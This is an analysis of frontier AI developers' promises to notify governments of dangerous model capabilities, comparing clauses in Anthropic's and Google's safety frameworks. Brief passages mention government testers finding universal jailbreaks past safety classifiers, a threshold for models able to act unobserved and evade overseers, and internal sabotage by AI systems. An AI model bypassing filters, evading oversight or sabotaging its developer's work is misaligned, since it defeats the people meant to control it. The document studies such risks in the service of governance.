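# Frontier AI developers' promises to tell governments about dangerous capabilities

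## Capability thresholds and why a government would want to be told

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies test new models for abilities that could help someone do harm on a very large scale, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Some have also made notification promises, which are public statements that they will tell a government, or at least aim to, if a model turns out to have such an ability.

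Some promises to notify governments appear in a developer's safety framework, its published policy for testing for severe risks and responding to them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

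### How a developer finds out

When developers finish training a model, they do not fully know what it can do. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues point out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) that new abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed for some time. Developers therefore run evaluations, which test whether a model has a particular ability.

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky considered how to test whether a model helps people make chemical and biological weapons. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no relevant training basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but a developer can give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps and use a harmless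 organism. These tests are slow and expensive. Most evaluations in 2024 used a simpler method, quizzing the model on biology and chemistry.

The quiz is deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails it probably cannot advise a weapon-maker. Passing does not show that a model can, and better models pass more often. Testers will also underrate a model if they prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and overrate it if it has memorised similar questions from its training data.

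Someone then has to compare the results with the threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry describes a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent describes a model that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. People have to judge what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help, because test scores can't determine it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the company's safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

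OpenAI went through this sequence in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, describes a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. From these, the company concluded the night before the post that it could no longer rule out "Critical" ability in cyberattack. A model meets that threshold if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had met the threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, and wrote that it would work with government agencies to test the model. It did not say whether any agency had learned of the finding before the public did.

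### Why the knowledge starts out private

When a developer makes a finding like OpenAI's, it holds the only copy of the model and most of the test results, and it may already be using the model. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in-house before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own account that it used Mythos widely in-house during the later stages of the model's development.

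Outsiders can see little of what happens during that period. When a released product misbehaves, customers and journalists notice, and companies often fix it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that nothing similar happens with an internal model. It adds that internal models matter more than their small number of users would suggest, because companies use them to build the next generation.

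Companies may be keeping models private for longer before release. On 24 November 2026 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between private and public models to widen in any case, because release requires work on misuse filters, user interfaces and legal questions, which slows a company's progress on its next model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that when progress speeds up, the same delay in months means a bigger difference in ability. Of 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers'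 Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but if those who expected companies to keep such models private are right, a promise to tell a government "before release" would never take effect for some of the models that matter most.

### What a government could do with early notice

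A government that learned early of a dangerous capability could check whether other companies' models have it too, and could use the model itself to find and repair weaknesses in, for example, the computers that run the electricity grid. It could ask companies that make DNA to order to screen orders more strictly for dangerous sequences. It could also press the developer to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, warn allied governments, or tighten export controls. These measures come from a longer list by O'Brien and colleagues, who add that the head start lasts only while hostile actors do not know about the capability or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, also considers more ordinary preparations by police forces, schools and job-retraining services,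 and proposes that companies give notice before training starts.

Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in April 2026 when it restricted Mythos to a small group of large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to give cyber defenders time to strengthen their systems. Cyber defenders have had years to build channels for this sort of warning. Biology has no such established channels between government and industry, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine. Notice of a biological finding could therefore reach an official who has no plan for it.

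Two government bodies that already test AI models are the natural recipients. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) saw an advantage in the American institute being part of a standards agency rather than a regulator, since companies might worry less about what they shared with it. The paper still preferred that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, collect the reports and that specialist agencies act on each kind of threat.

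### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version defined levels of capability, matched each with safeguards, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks, and four more joined later.

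Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the approach in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment primer as "if-then commitments", a term he credited to an earlier paper. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or delay its plans. He hoped this would suit both people who expected dangerous models soon and people who never expected them, since the second group would be agreeing to little more than some testing. A notification promise has the same "if", but the "then" is that the company tells the government. This is much less of a burden than a pause, which is one reason to expect such promises to last longer. Karnofsky doubted that voluntary commitments would hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and wanted regulation to take over eventually.

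Anthropic changed its original pause commitment when it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" by itself. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay, but only in particular situations, such as when it holds a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, so quotations from safety frameworks like this one are hard to interpret without a version number and date.

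### The six parts of a promise

Six parts determine what a notification promise commits a company to. The trigger is the finding or event that sets off the notification, and the decider is the person or committee that rules on whether the trigger has occurred. The recipient is the government body that is notified. The content is what the company must send, and the deadline is how soon it must send it. The qualifiers are words such as "aim to" or "where appropriate", which can loosen any of the other five parts.

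A loosely worded promise, invented here as an example, might read, "We will aim to inform relevant authorities, where appropriate, if one of our models shows dangerous capabilities." A stricter version, also invented, might read, "Within 72 hours of a written finding by our chief safety officer that a model, released or not, meets the biological-weapons threshold in this policy, we will send CAISI and UK AISI our evaluation results and a description of the safeguards in force."

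| Part | Vague clause | Precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "shows dangerous capabilities" | a written finding that a model, released or not, meets a stated threshold |
| Decider | none | the chief safety officer |
| Recipient | "relevant authorities" | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Content | none | evaluation results and safeguards in force |
| Deadline | none | 72 hours from the finding |
| Qualifying words | "aim to", "where appropriate" | none |

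A company could do nothing and still comply with the vague clause, because no outsider could point to an occasion when notice was clearly "appropriate". The precise clause is much better but still has gaps. The 72 hours start when the officer signs, not when the test result comes in, so an officer who takes six weeks to sign delays notice to the government by six weeks. And a company that concluded only that it could not rule out the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, would not have found that the model "meets" it, so it would not have to give notice.

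Many of the 66 experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Vague definitions are likely to produce too many reports from companies afraid of liability and too few from companies that doubt the law would protect them for reporting. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and a trigger tied to one test would miss a danger that the test's designers had not thought of. Companies have less excuse for being vague about who will receive a report and by when, because they can decide both today without knowing anything about future models.

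### Notification, incident reports, testing and publication

A capability notification tells a government that a model has become able to do something dangerous, while an incident report covers something that has already gone wrong. Existing incident databases record events such as a facial-recognition system picking out the wrong person for arrest or trading algorithms disrupting a market, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kraprayoon and colleagues see value in both kinds of report, but argue for capability reports because these can arrive before the worst incidents happen. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had both an incident and a capability finding. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The capability finding concerned only what Astra might be able to do, and OpenAI wrote that Astra had no part in the break-in.

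In government testing, officials examine a model or its safeguards themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI and UK AISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen out dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found several ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request), and that the companies used the results to strengthen them. An agency with this access may learn more than it could from any letter. But it learns only about the systems and questions it has time to examine, and a test of safeguards does not necessarily reveal what the developer has concluded about a threshold.

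Publishing a risk analysis informs everyone at once, including hostile actors. Anthropic, for instance, commits to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. If the government first learns of the model from that analysis, the company may have known of the possible risks for a month, and the government has no time to prepare before hostile actors learn of them too.

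## What each company's own safety policy promises

Anthropic and Google have each promised in a safety framework to tell governments about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic made the promise in one firm sentence, which it removed when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Google's framework still included a promise in April 2026, but with so many conditions that Google would rarely have to act on it. At least ten other companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, so these two examples are not enough to describe the industry.

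### Anthropic's clause in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, promised in one sentence of Section 7.2 that the company "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard.

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of safeguards, some against misuse by users and some against theft of the model's weights. ASL-2 was the default, and every Anthropic model was at that level when the version took effect. It involved training models to refuse harmful requests, publishing a description of each significant new model, and keeping security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, the safeguards had to hold up against people who kept trying to misuse the model, and the security had to protect the weights from criminals and other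 attackers not backed by a state.

A model needed more than ASL-2 if it reached any of four capability thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, and the second if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The other two concerned the automation of AI research, so the clause also covered that.

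For the threshold about people with basic training, Anthropic compared what such people could achieve using the model with what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023. It assumed they had funding and up to a year, but no initial specialist knowledge. The fixed date matters for a notification promise because a baseline that moved with the available technology could have let Anthropic avoid giving notice. It could have argued that a dangerous model added little because a competitor's model was just as dangerous.

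The clause also handled uncertain test results well. After full testing, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the thresholds. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed one and upgrade to ASL-3. Because the model would then need more than ASL-2, Anthropic would have to notify the government, even though nobody had established that the model was dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold. A finding like that would have been enough to require a notice under Anthropic's clause.

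Astra's threshold was about cyberattacks, however, and version 2.2 had no threshold for those. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation and might require stronger safeguards. It promised to test models for cyber abilities, talk to experts and consider restricting who could use models that had them. A model that was extremely good at breaking into computers would have triggered the notice only if Anthropic had decided, without a threshold to go by, that ASL-2 safeguards were too weak for it.

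Any notice from Anthropic also depended on its testing. It promised full testing only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if it had at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could order a full test at other times. Otherwise Anthropic did not have to test further, and it would not give notice if a model crossed a threshold without its knowledge.

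The rest of the sentence did not identify who would decide, set a deadline or specify what Anthropic had to report. Elsewhere, the policy left questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and unintended ambiguities to that officer or the chief executive. Anthropic could notify any part of the US government it considered relevant, and the promise did not cover other countries' governments. Anthropic could have met the promise's literal terms by sending a one-line email to a single federal office months after releasing the model.

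Anthropic's policy set stricter requirements for informing the company's own overseers. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to notify the board "promptly" of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk. If the company needed stopgap safeguards because ASL-3 was not ready, it had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. A government would probably want details most in that situation, but the policy did not entitle it to any.

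The notices would also have become less informative over time. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in the same month that version 2.2 took effect. Any later model of similar ability would need at least the same safeguards, so each new flagship would require another notice. A model that needed ASL-4 would also require one, but Anthropic could have worded it exactly like a notice for ASL-3. An agency would have learned little from the fifth notice except that Anthropic had built another model.

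### The footnotes

Two footnotes in version 2.2 partly made up for the missing content. Anthropic had promised to publish summaries of its test reports whenever it deployed a model. Footnote 18 covered models that it did not deploy publicly because they were still in training or were getting only a limited release. For these, Anthropic wrote, "we will likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity".

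"Likely" is a weak word, and opening the sentence with "We currently expect" weakens it further. But unlike the main clause, the footnote specified what would be shared and did not depend on a threshold, so it could have covered a model that had passed every test comfortably. It also applied to models that the public would not hear about, and it was Anthropic's only statement in the policy that a government would probably learn such a model's test results when nobody else did.

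Anthropic wrote in footnote 20 that it kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to add safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An agency that already had the list could have at least partly understood even a one-line notice.

Anthropic firmly promised to notify the government, but did not commit to what the notice would contain. Only the footnote mentioned "evaluation details", and only as something the company would likely share. Anthropic could easily have fixed this by moving "evaluation details" into the clause, changing "likely" to "will", and setting a deadline in days.

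### How the clause disappeared

The clause was probably older than version 2.2, because the only change Anthropic records in that version is to the kinds of insider that ASL-3 security has to stop. Anthropic describes version 2.1, from March 2025, as adding and clarifying thresholds. This suggests that the clause first appeared in version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, or in the original policy of September 2023. The changelog entry for version 2.0 includes new measures for "internal and external accountability", but government notice is not among its examples.

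Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the clause and contains no promise to notify any government that a model has become dangerous. It also removed the footnote about sharing evaluation details.

Anthropic did not point this out in its records of changes. In the two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0, it calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post explaining the reasoning, but does not list individual changes. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a web page with every version of the policy. As of May 2026, that page had redlines, which are copies marked up to show each alteration, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It had none for version 3.0, which changed far more than the others, and its summary of that version does not mention the clause. Anyone who wanted to know what had happened to the clause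 had to compare the old and new policies.

In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Nobody would expect the log to list every altered sentence in a complete rewrite, but dropping a promise to a government is more significant, and recording it would have taken only one more line.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, contains no notice clause, although Anthropic has revised the policy several times since dropping it. In April 2026 the company clarified its AI research threshold and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. Version 3.4 made five more changes, mostly to the scope, redaction and review of Anthropic's public reports.

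Anthropic writes in the policy that it handles the requirements of laws with their own definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, in "separate compliance frameworks". These frameworks describe how the company will meet its legal duties. Anthropic cannot remove those duties by editing a framework, and in that respect a law gives more assurance than the old clause did. But a legislature may require something narrower than notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

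### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its safety policy was that a developer that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. It added that careful companies would then lose the chance to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument about pausing does not apply to notification, because telling an agency about a test result does not stop a training run or delay a release. Anthropic could notify the agency one day and release the model the next, and its competitors would gain nothing. Notification could put Anthropic at a disadvantage if officials responded by restricting the model, but Anthropic does not make that argument in the policy.

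A better explanation is that Anthropic stopped defining ASL levels in advance. It found that fixed lists of controls for future levels of ability were "overly rigid", and preferred to describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. It now uses the ASL labels only for safeguards that already exist. The old trigger, "stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard", depended on the series of levels and would have been an odd threshold without the higher ones.

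For that reason, Anthropic could not simply copy the sentence across, but it could have rewritten it. Version 3.0 has its own table of capability thresholds, and Anthropic must discuss in its public reports whether it believes its models have crossed them. A sentence such as "We will notify CAISI when we conclude that a model has crossed a threshold in section 1" would have fitted the new structure.

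Anthropic also wanted to keep the policy to its "most central measures" and handle legal obligations elsewhere, which may be the best explanation for the missing clause. By February 2026 some laws already required developers to report to governments, so a company might well see its own promise as redundant. Anthropic did not give this reason in the policy or the changelog.

More broadly, critics of the rewrite asked what Anthropic was doing to change a system in which safety depends on what each company decides for itself, since Anthropic holds that it should not. Defenders answered that the new policy was part of that work. Under it, Anthropic publishes an account of its risks, describes what the whole industry would have to do, and tries to build up a profession of outside reviewers, all of which could help legislators later. Similarly, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very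 different ideas of a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should decide which developers have made an adequate argument.

This is a reasonable defence of the rewrite as a whole, but it makes the loss of the clause harder to understand. A government cannot judge a company's argument about a model if it doesn't know the model exists. Anthropic has since asked governments, in its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), to require developers to disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis and to answer to the government. A company can consistently want a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone, provided that following it alone would put the company at a disadvantage. Pausing alone would do that, but sending a letter to CAISI would not.

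In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes how one company's practices can influence its rivals (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He uses this to defend Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, and the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's. A public promise to notify the government would suit the same strategy, since a rival could copy it quickly.

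### What Anthropic promises now

The main replacement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Each report must cover the threats the company considered, the evidence about what its models can do, and its safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

An official who reads one of these reports will learn far more than the old clause guaranteed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section of more than fifty pages on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The section includes chapters on how internal use is monitored and on the limits of the analysis, and the report's introduction has notes on how it covers unreleased models.

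The disadvantage is that developments can go unreported for months. Anthropic may end a report's coverage up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. The company partly fills this gap with separate analyses of individual models. One is due when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but because the analysis accompanies the release, it gives the government no advance notice.

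Anthropic still has a 30-day deadline to publish an analysis for models used only inside the company, but the kinds of risk that count have changed since February. Version 3.0 of its policy covered risks from any capability threshold in the policy, including the two for chemical and biological weapons, while version 3.4 covers only risks from misaligned models or automated research. In the changelog for version 3.3, in May, Anthropic describes a change to these separate analyses as a refinement.

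Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could guide a team through designing a new pathogen, and keeps the model in-house. Under version 2.2, it would have had to notify the US government. Under version 3.4, the biological finding alone does not oblige Anthropic to publish anything. The change has some logic, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. But they could steal it, and a government that knew about the model could help guard it. A model that good at biology might well be good enough at AI research to require an analysis anyway, but the policy should not depend on that coincidence.

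Anthropic may redact the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. The unredacted text goes to the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees, and sometimes to outside reviewers, but the policy does not provide for sending it to a government. If Anthropic removes a passage because it would help someone build a weapon, a biosecurity official has no right under the policy to see it, even though that is the passage the official most needs.

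If AI systems become able to help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these "with policymakers". This advice about threats could be useful to a health ministry, but Anthropic could give it without mentioning that one of its own models had gained this ability. The plan also appears in a column of the policy's main table that, according to a footnote, is an overview and does not indicate "any separate or additional plans".

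The threshold for this advice has also changed. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, it was significant help towards weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May 2026, harm comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The model meets the threshold if the programme could use it in place of that specialist to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. The new test is more concrete than the old one, and different enough that a model could meet one and not the other.

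Anthropic also replaced a commitment to push for regulation with a commitment to publish what it did to encourage it. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Now, if Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its competitors, it must describe in its Risk Report what it did to encourage regulation. Outsiders can hold the company to this more easily, but it could comply even if it had little to report.

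### Google's four conditions

In section 5.2 of its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, Google writes that it will "aim to share" information with government authorities. The framework governs the models built by Google DeepMind. The commitment applies only if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, the risk is unmitigated and material to overall public safety, and sharing the information would help to make AI safer.

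Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and AI research. The list is wider than Anthropic's was, and including cyberattack is an advantage.

Google must first find that a model has reached the level. It does a full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company, but it may skip this for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version only if that version has meaningfully better abilities that could undermine the earlier case for its safety. Google says risk management continues throughout development, "as appropriate", but the only fixed point for a full assessment is the first external deployment, so a model that stays inside the company for a year might not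 get one.

Google has two earlier warning signs, but neither triggers its promise to tell governments. One is the alert threshold, a result that suggests a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model hits an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, with help from outside experts "as needed". If the model is far from that level and the risk is still acceptable, Google may reset the threshold. Telling governments at this stage would give them some time to prepare.

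Version 3.1 of Google's policy added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that carry significant risk but fall short of the critical level. They cover weapons and the combined area of AI research and misalignment. Google applies safeguards in proportion to the risk when a model reaches one of these levels. Google's promise to tell governments refers only to critical levels, so it does not cover the additional dangers that Google now tracks.

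One of the changes may have shortened the list of things that could lead to disclosure. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025), the critical levels included some for misalignment, meant to detect when a model could reason well enough to undermine human control. Google called these levels exploratory and did not attach rules for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, the level for stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's ability to act unobserved and to understand its own circumstances) is a tracked level rather than a critical one. On a literal reading, a model that became good at evading its overseers could have met the first condition under version 3.0, but that ability alone no longer meets it.

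The requirement that the risk be "unmitigated" excludes the most common case. When a model reaches a critical level, Google usually adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable and then releases the model. If the safeguards work, or Google believes they do, the risk is mitigated and Google doesn't have to tell the government. By contrast, Anthropic's old clause required notice when a model needed stronger safeguards, even after Anthropic had put them in place.

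It also matters how Google decides that a risk is acceptable. For misuse, one factor it lists is what other companies' public models can do. Google reasons that if similar models are already available with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is a sensible way to judge the effect of one release, but it is a bad test for whether to tell the government. Google could keep quiet about a dangerous ability because several companies' models now have it, which officials would surely also want to know. Google might read "unmitigated" more strictly than this, but the framework leaves it free to use the same test when deciding whether to tell the government.

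The word "unmitigated" is even harder to apply to internal models. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external deployment. Its staff could therefore be using a model with a critical ability in biology without the filters a public release would need, and the model's risk would be unmitigated in the plain sense of the word. Google could reply that the risk is not material to overall public safety while only its own staff can use the model, in which case the second condition would be met but not the third.

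The definition already refers to severe harm, and the third condition adds to it. Google would have to conclude that a model could cause severe harm, that its safeguards had not dealt with this, and, separately, that the public as a whole was at material risk. A company seems unlikely to write this about its own model except in an emergency.

Google could fail the last condition in good faith if it believed that an agency would leak the information or that officials could do nothing useful with it. Those are fair worries, but Google would still be the one judging whether the government ought to know, and the government cannot contest a decision it does not know about.

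If all four conditions hold, Google's promise covers more useful information than Anthropic's did. The information may include the model characteristics that bear on the risk, evaluation results, and the company's mitigation plans, which an agency could use. But Google sets no deadline and names no particular agency or country, and because it promises only to "aim to" share the information, a failure to share would not clearly break the promise.

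Both recent versions also contain a looser sentence about governments. Google writes that, where appropriate, it "may engage relevant external actors, including governments" to inform how it develops and deploys models, and version 3.0 has almost the same wording. Google was already free to do this, and the sentence doesn't commit it to doing so.

### The clauses applied to the same model

An invented example shows the differences. A developer finds that its new model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It builds and tests filters, decides they are good enough, and releases the model. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the developer owed the US government a notice, though it might have come late and lacked substance. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the government can read about it in a public analysis. Under Google's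 version 3.1, the developer owes the government nothing, because the filters have mitigated the risk.

Suppose that a month after the release someone finds a reliable way round the filters, and the developer cannot fix it. Google's clause would then apply, because the model is at a critical level, the risk is no longer mitigated, and members of the public can use the dangerous ability. Anthropic's old clause would have added nothing at this point, since the model had needed stronger safeguards all along. But a warning this late is close to an incident report. Google's promise is most likely to take effect after safeguards have failed, and a government that wanted time to prepare would have needed the warning when the model reached the alert threshold.

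The table sets out Anthropic's two lapsed statements, the advice on weapons that it still offers, and Google's promise.

| | Anthropic: notice clause | Anthropic: footnote 18 | Anthropic: advice on new weapons | Google: disclosure clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.2 (May 2025) | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Trigger | a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | Anthropic does not deploy a model publicly | AI can replace scarce expertise in new chemical or biological weapons | a Critical Capability Level, an unmitigated risk, material to public safety, and sharing would help |
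| Decider | not stated; Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | not stated; Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | not stated; Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Google |
| Recipient | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "policymakers" | government authorities, none named |
| Content | not stated | evaluation details | routes to an attack, policy recommendations | model characteristics, evaluation results, mitigation plans |
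| Deadline | none | none | none | none |
| Qualifying words | none | "currently expect", "likely" | part of an overview, not a separate plan | "aim to" |
| Still in force? | no, absent since version 3.0 (February 2026) | no, absent since version 3.0 (February 2026) | yes, as of version 3.4 | yes, as of version 3.1 |

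## When the dangerous capability is AI research itself

A model can also become dangerous by getting very good at building AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have an AI research threshold, a capability threshold defined by how far AI automates or speeds up the development of more AI. Anthropic worries that faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. Officials who learn that AI research has doubled its pace have less time to prepare for any of these threats, not just a single one such as biological weapons.

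A model's weapons and hacking abilities mostly do harm when outsiders use them, and outsiders can't use the model until the developer releases it or loses control of its weights. A model that automates AI research works inside the company, so the risk starts when staff begin to rely on it, and the company may never have a reason to release it. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it said the threat behind its lower AI research threshold was generally sabotage by AI systems within the company, not theft.

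The best evidence is also inside the company. When testing a model for weapons capabilities, testers have to guess how much more a determined attacker could get out of it than they did. Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own progress to judge whether it is near the threshold. It expects any acceleration in research to come from models integrated into how the company works, rather than from a model alone.

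This makes government testing a poor substitute for notice. CAISI could get access to a model and test its knowledge of pathogens, but those tests would not show whether Google's research had sped up since the spring. To find that out, CAISI would need records of experiments, training runs and computing power that only Google has.

### Where each company draws the line

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic defines the threshold broadly enough to include research on energy, robotics and weapons, where sudden progress could also upset the balance of power. For now it tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress has doubled, or if Anthropic expects it to double, provided that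 automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Meeting the doubling test requires squaring the yearly gain, because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 3-fold increase in computing power and a 3-fold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, which multiply to a 9-fold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much. An 18-fold gain would equal only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

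Automated researchers could probably find better algorithms more easily than they could build data centres. If computing power kept growing 3-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach the total of 81. That much algorithmic progress normally takes three years. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Version 3.0 had left it unclear whether Anthropic meant doubled productivity or doubled progress, and Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1, in April 2026.

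The baseline used to be firmer. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated average progress between early 2018 and early 2024 at 35-fold a year. It multiplied 4.2-fold growth in computing power by a 2.8-fold gain from algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after the main training run. Doubling that rate meant fitting two years of progress into one, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 times 35 is 1,225), measured on the most capable model in the world. An outsider with decent public data could have tried to do this calculation. Anthropic now compares progress partly with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, a rate that nobody can look up. The 81-fold figure is only an illustration, so it does not show that Anthropic has lowered the threshold from 1,000-fold.

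Google has two levels for this capability. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Google puts no number on "substantially", and a model can't meet this test until the acceleration has happened. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. "Any team" could mean that the model only has to be able to replace one team, or that it has to be able to replace whichever team one picks, which is much harder to meet.

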